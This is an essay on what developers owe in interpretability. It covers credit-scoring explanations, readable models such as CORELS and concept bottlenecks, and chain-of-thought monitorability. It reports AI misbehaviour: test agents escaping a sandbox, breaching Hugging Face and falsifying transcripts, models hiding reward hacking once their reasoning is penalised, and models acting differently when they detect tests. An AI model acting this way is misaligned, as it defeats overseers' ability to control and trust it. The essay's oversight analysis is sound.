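| Public | Whether the developer's claims are true. An independent examiner checks them and keeps commercial secrets. | Every year. The examiner can reproduce each published error rate. | At every release. The examiner confirms that the model in use is the one that auditors tested. | Claims checkable without full disclosure |

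### The credit-scoring model

The maximum error rate for explanations can be set by counting the people who would receive false ones. If a lender refuses 400,000 applications a year and 1% of its explanations are false, 4,000 people will contest or try to fix the wrong thing. A rate of 1 in 1,000 reduces that to 400.

To check the stricter rate, an examiner takes a refused application, changes the fact given as decisive in the explanation, and reruns the model to see whether the decision changes as predicted. By the 3/*n* rule for clean tests, she needs about 3,000 randomly chosen cases without a failure. Running these on a computer costs little, so the lender and its regulator can set the rate mainly by the harm to applicants.

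This test needs only black-box access, but it can miss a forbidden factor. SHAP, a popular method, gives each input a share of the credit for a decision. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) warns that a developer can manipulate SHAP so that harmless inputs appear to matter while the model relies on a sensitive one. The regulator's auditor therefore removes the racial information from the model's activations and counts the decisions that change.

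She should test that information at its normal strength, because the Gemma 3 experiment reversed decisions only after the researchers had magnified it. Removing anything from a network may damage it, so she can also remove an unrelated signal of the same size and see whether that changes as many decisions.

An accurate explanation can still be useless to a loan applicant. Orgad and colleagues treat understandability as separate from faithfulness, and they call for experiments with people because explanations do not reliably improve human performance. A lender could test understandability by giving applicants the explanation and asking which change would have got them the loan. It should also check that two runs on the same application produce the same explanation.

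Sengupta and colleagues propose "audit hooks", which permanently log each decision and the parts of the model that produced it. Certifiers could then repeat the same tests on every new version, and insurers could estimate the risk of failure. The researchers concede that the tools and trained staff for this do not yet exist at scale. A credit model requires less, because an examiner can reproduce any refusal years later if the developer keeps each version of the model and the lender keeps each application.

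### The frontier agent

An agent may take thousands of actions on one task, and nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes what an agent's overseers have to look for: mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and strategies that nobody approved. An examiner has to ask whether the agent is pursuing anything it should not be, which is a broader question than whether the credit model uses race.

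To measure how well auditors answer that question, someone has to know the right answer beforehand. In an auditing game, one team plants a known flaw in a model and another team tries to find it. Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and gave it to four teams who did not know the objective. This showed how such a test can work, but testing one model gives almost no information about how many flaws auditors would miss across many models.

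If auditors examine *n* models, each with a different planted objective, and find every objective, their true miss rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95% confidence. For ten models, that is about 26%. To show a miss rate below 5%, the developer would have to train 59 flawed models, and the auditors would have to find the objective in all of them. Planted objectives may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training. The credit specification can set a standard fifty times stricter because its test cases are ordinary loan applications.

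Agents may also recognise that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum contributor cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator used interpretability tools to review each transcript. In 43% of them, the model's internal awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A specification for agents should require an estimate of this effect, because a miss rate measured while a model is behaving well for the test may not apply afterwards.

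An incident in July 2026 suggests that the duty to monitor has to cover a developer's own experiments as well as the products it sells. Agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its usual monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was not running that monitoring at the time.

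Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, then spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not question the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Developers can prevent both problems with existing technology by storing logs where agents cannot edit them and keeping a working copy of any model involved in an incident.

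Outsiders need a way to check a developer's claims without receiving its weights. To detect tampering, Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. An independent examiner could use something similar to confirm that customers are getting the model that auditors tested, but this would not show whether the model is safe. Verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is harder, and Orgad and colleagues describe it as largely unsolved even when the weights are public.

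### When no adequate method exists

A developer can meet most of the credit specification now. For the agent, no one has shown that auditors can find 19 out of 20 hidden objectives, and the developer has to address that gap.

A developer should at least disclose its uncertainty about a model's safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its safety case into separate claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful aims the developer did not intend) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists weaknesses, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 then raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Readers could see that the company had become less confident, but it still released the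 models, so disclosure does not substitute for limits on deployment.

A developer can limit a system's use without banning it. An agent that can only propose code changes for a person to approve can do less damage with a hidden objective than one with direct access to a bank's payment system. The developer could widen the agent's permissions as the measured miss rate falls. Customers would lose some useful work in the meantime, and competitors may not accept the same restraint. But where a failure would be irreversible and there is no other evidence of reliability, the developer cannot justify unrestricted use to the people who would bear the risk.

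Research is the slowest remedy and may never reach the desired error rate. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that high reliability may be out of reach by any method, and that interpretability is most useful as an additional check whose mistakes differ from those of other checks. Two methods that each miss 20% of hidden objectives will together miss 4% if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if they fail on the same models. Developers should therefore report which flaws each method missed, as well as its average error rate.

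### Amodei's race and the 2027 target

In April 2025 Amodei argued for interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which describes a race between interpretability and AI's growing capability. He traces many of AI's dangers to its opacity. Developers cannot rule out that a model has learned to deceive, because a deceptive model would behave well in tests. They also have to try tricks on a model to find out which ones make it reveal dangerous knowledge.

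He wants an "MRI for AI", a check-up that is very likely to find a wide range of problems in a model, from a tendency to lie to gaps in its defences. Developers would scan a model, correct it and scan it again. He warns them not to train directly on the results, because the scan would then no longer be an independent test.

By then Anthropic had found over 30 million features, which are combinations of neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts, in its medium-sized Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion. He was willing to bet that the full check-up would arrive within five to ten years, but he expected AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027. He called it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Anthropic's more modest goal for 2027 was that "interpretability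 can reliably detect most model problems".

Amodei asked companies and academics to put more effort into interpretability research. He also supported restrictions on chip exports to China, arguing that democracies with a one- or two-year lead could use part of it to understand their models before building more powerful ones. He opposed a law requiring companies to scan their models, at least at that stage, because the practice was too undeveloped for anyone to say what should be required. He preferred to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release, so that they could learn from one another and the public could see which were more responsible. He published a regulatory proposal in June 2026.

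His objection is strong against a law that prescribes a particular scan, but weak against requirements to keep working copies of models, protect logs from tampering or publish miss rates on planted flaws, because a legislator can describe these precisely. His complaint about a mandate also applies to Anthropic's target, since without a list of problems and a detection rate, nobody can tell whether the company can detect "most" of them "reliably".

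Anthropic's reports since then show wider use of interpretability but not that level of reliability. In February 2026 the company committed to making interpretability add meaningful information to its pre-release assessments by 1 October, beyond what behavioural tests provide. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records only "moderate confidence" in this part of a broader goal, partly because the techniques might take longer to apply to a new model than the release schedule allowed. On 19 October the company retired the broader goal. It reported that all its recent system cards included evidence from interpretability, but that it had tested its safety arguments on deliberately flawed models less extensively than intended. Its current roadmap has no dated goal for interpretability.

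*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team has also moved from trying to understand networks completely to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. A Chinese account of the update, 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), adds that Anthropic does not consider its methods of monitoring activations reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Anthropic probably would not describe its tools this way if it expected to meet the 2027 deadline comfortably.

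Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them. This suits a duty to answer particular questions, but it could take resources from the basic research that later methods will depend on. The computer scientist David Bau argues that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept his point and ask only that the field keep track of practical results. Lindsey's team also continues some basic research.

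### Paying for the research

Public money could pay for research that each company would rather leave to its competitors. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, makes three proposals to the US government, including one to make interpretability a strategic priority in the national plan for AI research. Agencies such as the National Science Foundation would then include it in their budget requests to Congress. The government could distribute the money through grants, prizes, tax credits or advance commitments to buy successful tools.

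FAS also proposes agreements under which government experts would attack AI systems meant for high-stakes uses, and interpretability researchers would help fix the weaknesses the experts found. When agencies buy AI for such uses, FAS would have them favor more interpretable systems by counting poor understanding of a system as part of its cost.

The purchasing proposal would reward developers for interpretability without requiring it, but it needs a way to rank systems. FAS admits that this is currently difficult and suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop the measures. Until it does, agencies could ask bidders for results on tests like those for the credit model. Orgad and colleagues supply a useful condition for any such measure, that it compare interpretability with simpler methods such as better prompts or further training. Otherwise the government might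 pay extra for interpretability tools that work no better than those methods.

Neither Amodei's essay nor the FAS memo gives a budget, and published figures on spending are poor. Longterm Wiki's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a machine-written reference page, puts worldwide investment at $75–150 million a year, which is at best a rough guess. Without figures from the companies, outsiders cannot judge whether a developer is meeting a duty to invest. Each developer could publish how many researchers and how much computing power it devotes to examining its models, relative to building them, without revealing anything about how the models work.

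## Choosing a model design that people can read

Interpretability researchers mostly study finished models, but a developer can make examination easier before training starts. The developer can make a model interpretable by design, by restricting it to a form that people can read, or train it without that restriction and rely on examining the result later. The loan-scoring rule, with its three terms and a cut-off, is an extreme case of restriction. A developer has a duty to prefer the readable design only where it performs as well as the alternative, so the duty depends on how much the restriction reduces accuracy.

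### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that using only models people can read often doesn't reduce accuracy. She begins with explanations that use a simpler model to stand in for the original. If the stand-in matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. The stand-in must therefore be wrong in some cases, and no applicant can be sure that the explanation of her own case is right.

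A stand-in can also match the original's outputs while relying on different information. In the US crime data Rudin has worked with, race correlates with age and criminal record. A simple model could therefore use race to reproduce the predictions of a system that uses only age and record. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it said that COMPAS, the secret score used in bail decisions, depended on race.

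Rudin argues that complicated models are often no more accurate than readable ones on structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as income or number of arrests. People put up with such explanations because they believe otherwise. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed set of data. Reading the results let the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well, and one from her group won a prize.

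She explains such results with the "Rashomon set", the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

*R*(*ε*) = { *f* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *ε* }

Because any dataset is finite, many different models may fit it about equally well, with error rates within a small tolerance of the most accurate available model's. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include one that some simpler model can closely approximate. That simpler model will then be nearly as accurate, and so will also belong to the set.

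Rudin presents this as a hypothesis, so it gives a developer a reason to look for a readable model but no guarantee of finding one. The search can be computationally hard, and many organisations have no analysts trained to do it. A company that charges for each prediction also has little reason to look for a free rule that works just as well. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning do not try to build an interpretable model.

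### A four-line alternative to COMPAS

Rudin's main example is a model that predicts whether someone will face a new criminal charge within two years. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) gives it in full:

1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
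4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

A 22-year-old woman with two prior offences meets the second condition. If she had only one, she would reach the last line, and the prediction would change. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff enter 1% of them incorrectly, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

An algorithm called CORELS learned the list from data. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

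(share of cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules)

With *λ* set to 0.005, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be included. CORELS eliminates whole families of lists without testing each one, and can prove that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower value.

The researchers compared the two systems on 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida. They trained CORELS on nine tenths of the records and tested it on the rest, doing this ten times with a different tenth held out each time. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0%. Neither figure is impressive, since a model that predicted no new charge for anyone would have been right 54% of the time.

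The test supports a narrower conclusion than Rudin's general claim. With this many cases, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 1.6 percentage points, so COMPAS could be about one point better. CORELS also had the advantage of being trained on records from the same county. COMPAS is not a neural network, either. Experts designed it, and based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. Courts therefore seem to have gained no accuracy from a secret score, but the comparison is weak evidence about how much accuracy they would lose by using a readable model instead of a large neural network.

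The rule list was readable but still unfair, as both systems wrongly predicted new charges for Black defendants much more often than for white ones. Readers can at least see a possible reason in the list, which relies on prior offences. Black defendants in this dataset averaged 4.4 prior offences, against 2.6 for white defendants. A defence lawyer can object to that rule in court, which is hard to do with a secret score.

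The list also varied between training samples. Seven of the ten produced it or an equivalent, but the other three produced a list with an added rule that predicts a new charge for people aged 23–25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with two prior offences would get opposite predictions depending on which records the developer used. This is a drawback of a large Rashomon set. Anyone can see the disagreement by comparing the two lists, whereas two opaque models could differ in the same way without anyone noticing.

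### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

Rules like these do not work on photographs, because a single pixel means nothing. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide the task into two stages:

*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

For a knee X-ray, the network *g* estimates concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second stage, *f*, predicts how severe the arthritis is from those estimates alone. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that value and *f* will recalculate the severity, but she still can't read how *g* arrived at its estimate.

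Developers can train the two stages separately, with *f* learning from the true concept labels (independent training). They can also train *g* first and then train *f* on *g*'s estimates (sequential training), or train both at once (joint training). The researchers tried all three on 36,369 X-rays with ten labelled concepts and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes, such as wing colour.

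| Design | X-rays: typical error in severity grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but on the birds even the best version raised the error rate by 2.4 percentage points. It also requires people to label the concepts in the training data, which may be expensive.

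The concept values may carry more information than their names suggest. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The training and test data contained no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were false for every image. The model should therefore have done no better than guessing, but it was right 69% of the time.

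The model could do this because *g* produces a probability for each concept instead of a plain yes or no. A digit that looks slightly like a 4 gets a slightly higher value, and *f* learned to use these small differences. Researchers call this leakage. If *C* is the true concept, *Ĉ* the model's estimate and *Y* the correct final answer, leakage about the answer means that

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

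where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In a lending model, a "stable employment" score of 0.71 instead of 0.74 might reveal something about an applicant's race. The lender would truthfully report that the decision depended on employment, and the explanation would still be misleading.

Simple remedies have not solved this. Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage even when they trained *g* without reference to the final task. Adding spare unlabelled concepts to absorb the extra information did not stop it either. Converting each value to a yes or no helps, but a large enough set of yes-or-no concepts can still carry unintended information.

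Leakage is also easy to miss because it does not lower a model's accuracy, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out, so a developer has to test for it directly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one test, in which the developer shuffles the concept labels among the training examples, retrains the model, and checks whether it still predicts well. Shuffled labels contain no information about the answer, so any remaining accuracy above chance must come from leakage. In this test and a related one, an earlier design leaked strongly, while the paper's new design showed no sign of leakage.

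*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful, because labelled concepts rarely cover everything a task requires. If nobody labelled whether animals have scales, a model restricted to the labelled concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. Some leakage can restore the lost accuracy, and if the model is trained suitably, people can still correct its concepts and improve its results. This is a good argument for a bird classifier, and perhaps for a diagnostic tool that doctors check. It is much weaker for lending, where the missing information may be something the lender has no right to use.

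### Language models with most connections removed

No short list of concepts covers what a language model has to handle, since people write about everything. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restrict the model's connections instead. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, so the model has less opportunity to spread one idea across many neurons. This method shapes the model during training, whereas researchers apply a sparse autoencoder to a finished model to separate its activations into features.

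To measure readability, the researchers chose 20 simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of each model as they could without losing its ability to do the task. The remaining part is the circuit for that task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. First, near the input, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another registers its type. Then an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The full circuit has nine connections. The model could still do the task when the researchers fixed everything outside the circuit at average values, but its performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit.

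Reading a circuit also let the researchers predict an error that a tester might never have thought to look for. One model judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute this average, and long lists did make the model close nested lists wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

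Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They expect such models will never match the efficiency of ordinary ones, and had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models, but this does not reduce the computing power that weight-sparse models need.

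Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models as research tools. They trained one alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had been used and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A developer could use the same method to study one important behaviour, such as deception, without rebuilding its whole product.

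### Labelled concepts in a commercial model

The company Guide Labs built a much larger readable model, Steerling-8B, by putting a concept bottleneck near the output of a language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has eight billion parameters. No suitable library of concepts existed, so the team used AI to tag millions of documents, grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

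Steerling gives every possible next token a score, *ℓ*, which is an exact sum:

*ℓ* = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The named concepts come from the library, and the model forms the unnamed ones itself. A user can see how much each concept added to a token's score, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents the model as the first that can trace any token to its input, to human concepts and to its training data. The link to training data is weaker than this suggests, because the system retrieves training passages that resemble the output but may not have caused it.

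Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison mixes the effect of the bottleneck with the effect of less training. In a more controlled test, the researchers trained smaller models with and without the bottleneck across a thousandfold range of computing power. The bottleneck caused a small penalty that did not grow with scale, and the concepts became easier to separate and recognise. If that continues, the penalty for using labelled concepts would stay small even in very large models, but the largest model the company has tried has eight billion parameters.

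Only a narrow part of the model is readable, and Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that people can understand all of it. The layers that determine which concepts are active remain opaque, so a user might learn that "credit risk" raised the score of the word "refuse" but not why that concept was active.

The company's measure of how much the concepts explain also needs careful interpretation, because it includes unnamed concepts, which have no human labels. If named concepts contributed 2 units to a score, unnamed ones 7 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 90%, although named concepts accounted for only 20%. An auditor should ask for the named share separately.

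A pseudonymous forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable when the concepts have no real effect on its decisions. Because the score is a sum, changing a concept's value necessarily changes the score, which answers part of the objection. But the label may still misdescribe the value, and Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Amodei's warning against training on the results of a scan applies here, because a model trained to match its labels needs an independent test of whether they are accurate.

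The design is already on the market. In June, *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform built on Steerling, initially available by invitation.

### Checkpoints that people can change

One readable layer shows only one moment in a computation. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that AI agents need several such layers so that an auditor can find and correct a faulty step before the agent acts. Yang proposes combining neural networks with symbolic systems, which work with explicit statements and rules. The networks would do the computation between checkpoints, and at each checkpoint the system would have to output its intermediate result in a form that people can read and change.

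In Yang's example, an agent handles a customer's refund request, and one checkpoint holds the refund amount. If the amount is wrong, an employee or an automatic check can change it, and the rest of the computation must use the new amount. A chain of thought does not guarantee this, because a model may write one amount and act on another.

Yang asks for only some parts of the network to be readable. A network can store far more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap, and a design that gave each concept its own place would lose most of that capacity. With checkpoints, the networks between them could still store overlapping concepts.

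This is still a proposal, with no trained model, size or benchmark result. Existing systems of this kind mostly handle one narrow task each. Nobody has built a symbolic vocabulary as broad as a language model's knowledge, although the Cyc project began trying in the 1980s. It is also unclear which parts of a task should follow exact rules and which depend on judgements of similarity. A company could already use checkpoints for refunds, where it knows in advance which quantities matter, but not for an agent that may receive any request.

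### Where the duty applies now

The duty to prefer a readable design is strongest for important decisions based on tables of data, such as lending, bail and welfare benefits. Readable models have often matched opaque ones for these decisions, and people can suffer serious harm from a mistake they cannot identify. A developer who wants to use an opaque model should have to show that it is better. Rudin's evidence dates from 2018 or earlier, so the developer should compare the models using current methods and its own data.

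The best design for medical images depends on the case. The knee X-ray result supports using a concept bottleneck model when doctors agree on the relevant concepts and someone has labelled them. But when trials have shown that an opaque model finds more disease, a hospital has good reason to use it.

For general-purpose language models and agents, the performance gap is still too large for developers to have a duty to choose a readable design. A weight-sparse model is too expensive, Yang's design has not been built at scale, and a company that needs the most capable model cannot replace it with Steerling. Sengupta and colleagues would accept some loss of capacity in exchange for models built from separate, sparse modules that auditors can inspect. That tradeoff may be reasonable for a company that can do its work with a weaker model, but current results do not justify requiring it of everyone.

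Even so, a developer can often divide the task. A lender could use a language model to read payslips and bank statements, and a scoring rule to make the decision. The language model would pass on only a few definite values, such as a monthly income of $4,000, which staff can check against the documents. A figure like this leaves much less room for leakage than a probability the model can adjust freely. The lender would still need to test whether the model misreads some groups' documents more often than others'.

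### Recording the search for a readable model

Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes uses. The stricter rule would forbid an opaque model wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. The other would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were. The organisation would then have to try those methods, and others could judge whether the gain in accuracy was worth the loss of interpretability.

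A convincing report has to show that the developer made a serious attempt to build a readable model. It should list the readable designs the developer tried and the time spent on each, because it would be unfair to compare a neural network tuned for a month with a rule list built in an afternoon. The developer should test all the models on the same unseen cases and give the results for each affected group. The developer should also ask some of the people who will use the readable model to predict its decisions, since a list of 200 rules may be no easier to follow than a network.

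Before it sees the results, the developer needs to decide how large a difference matters, or it can call any gap important. It also needs enough test cases to detect that difference. For models about as accurate as CORELS and COMPAS, reducing the margin of error to half a percentage point would take nearly 70,000 cases, ten times as many as the Broward County study had. A lender with millions of past loans has more than enough cases, but only for applicants it accepted.

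If the lender sets its limit at half a point and finds that a readable model is 0.2 points less accurate, with a margin of error of 0.2, it should use the readable model. If the gap were two points, it could choose the opaque model and record how many defaults or wrongful refusals it expected to avoid by doing so. It should repeat the search whenever it rebuilds the model, because better readable methods may have appeared.

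A developer that profits from an opaque model may still not search hard for a readable one. It should therefore keep the rejected models and the test data, so that an outside examiner can rerun the comparison and try to build a better readable model. If the examiner succeeds, the developer no longer has a reason to use the opaque model.

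## Keeping a model's written reasoning readable

No design with readable internals can yet replace the most capable language models, but most of these models already write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers encouraged this because it made the models better at hard problems, and as a side benefit it let people check the reasoning. A second AI model can check millions of chains of thought automatically. Developers can lose the ability to check a model's reasoning through choices unrelated to safety.

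### When a model needs to write things down

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can build only on results from the layers below. A model with 80 layers can therefore do roughly 80 steps in sequence before it produces a token. If a calculation needs more steps, the model must write intermediate results as text and read them back, which allows up to 80,000 steps over 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

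In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) treat a model's written reasoning as a form of working memory. They argue that an AI system would probably need sophisticated planning to cause serious harm, such as copying its own weights elsewhere unnoticed. As long as developers use ordinary transformers, the model would have to do some of that planning in writing.

The argument does not cover short tasks. Comparing an applicant's debts with her income may take so few steps that a model can do it within its layers, without written reasoning. The model can then decide to refuse the loan before it writes any reasons. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4 seldom mentioned religion when religion had changed its loan decisions. A chain of thought is likely to be better evidence of how an agent carried out a day-long task than of why a model refused a single loan.

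METR has measured how much a model's written reasoning helps a monitor, usually another AI model, detect misbehaviour. In its *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), agents tried to complete a side task without being noticed. Monitors that could read GPT-5's reasoning caught it over 50 percentage points more often than monitors that saw only its actions. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, and monitors caught it very often from its actions alone.

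Even when a model needs written reasoning to complete a task, that reasoning may not contain the information an examiner wants. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about the steps a model took from questions about what influenced it. A lending model might have to write out a long repayment calculation, but it would not need to write that the applicant's religion made it judge the result more harshly.

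### Hints that models used but did not mention

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

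The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but mentioned it less than 2% of the time in most of the settings.

A model can use a hint in a few steps, so these results are compatible with the argument about working memory. Later in 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that models struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor on tasks too hard to do without writing it out. The hint tests do refute the stronger claim that a chain of thought lists everything that affected the answer.

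A chain of thought can be unfaithful in three ways, according to Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, and each needs its own test:

- The model may justify an answer it had already reached. Planted hints test for this.
- It may need the extra computation that writing allows, although the words don't describe that computation. An examiner can alter or delete parts of the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse as expected.
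- It may carry information in its exact choice of words. An examiner can rephrase the reasoning without changing its meaning and see whether the model still succeeds.

A developer that reports a single "faithfulness score" has probably tested for only one of these. Davies and Bearman cite an encouraging study of 18 frontier models, in which Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of themselves help predict what the models do.

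### Choices that make reasoning harder to read

Grading a model's chain of thought during training is the best-documented way to make it unreliable. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model went on cheating but stopped writing about it. A developer that trains the reasoning to look better therefore risks hiding misbehaviour without stopping it.

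The same pressure can arise by accident. A software error may pass the reasoning to the program that grades the answers. Even a grader that sees only answers can affect the reasoning somewhat, because the same weights produce both, and a habit learned in one may spread to the other. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists both risks and identifies another, that a badly specified reward can make reasoning harder to monitor.

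OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, but every token costs money, so developers have a reason to penalize length. A penalty that removes repetition may do no harm, whereas a severe one rewards the model for skipping steps or inventing shorthand. Developers can check which has happened by measuring readability before and after applying the penalty. Reasoning can become hard to follow in practice. Davies and Bearman note that, in a report on an incident, OpenAI published "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from its own agents' reasoning.

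A more drastic choice is latent reasoning, in which the model reasons in vectors, the lists of numbers it uses internally, instead of words. A word preserves only a small part of what the model has computed, so feeding the vectors straight back in could make the model faster and more capable. Davies and Bearman report that some research models work this way, but no developer has confirmed using latent reasoning in place of text in a frontier model.

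"Looped" transformers go partway in that direction. They send a token through the same layers several times, so a model with 80 layers and four loops can do about 320 steps before it writes anything. Researchers call the longest such unwritten computation a model's *opaque serial depth*. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two looped models on eight tasks at different numbers of loops. Changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in the length of the text, so a developer can't show that a looped model is still readable just by showing that it writes as much as before.

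An agent's memory may also become unreadable. Current agents mostly keep notes and message one another in text, which investigators can read after an incident. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *Loss of Oversight* that future systems may store memories as vectors or keep changing their weights between sessions. Investigators would then have nothing to read, and might not even have the same model that caused the incident. A developer that adopts such a memory could at least save a copy of the system at regular intervals.

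### The 2025 position paper and the monitorability tax

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published a paper calling readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity. They admitted that monitors would miss some misbehaviour. They advised developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider the scores when deciding how to train a model and whether to deploy it. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. They allowed that a less readable model might be acceptable if the change that reduced readability also made the model safer.

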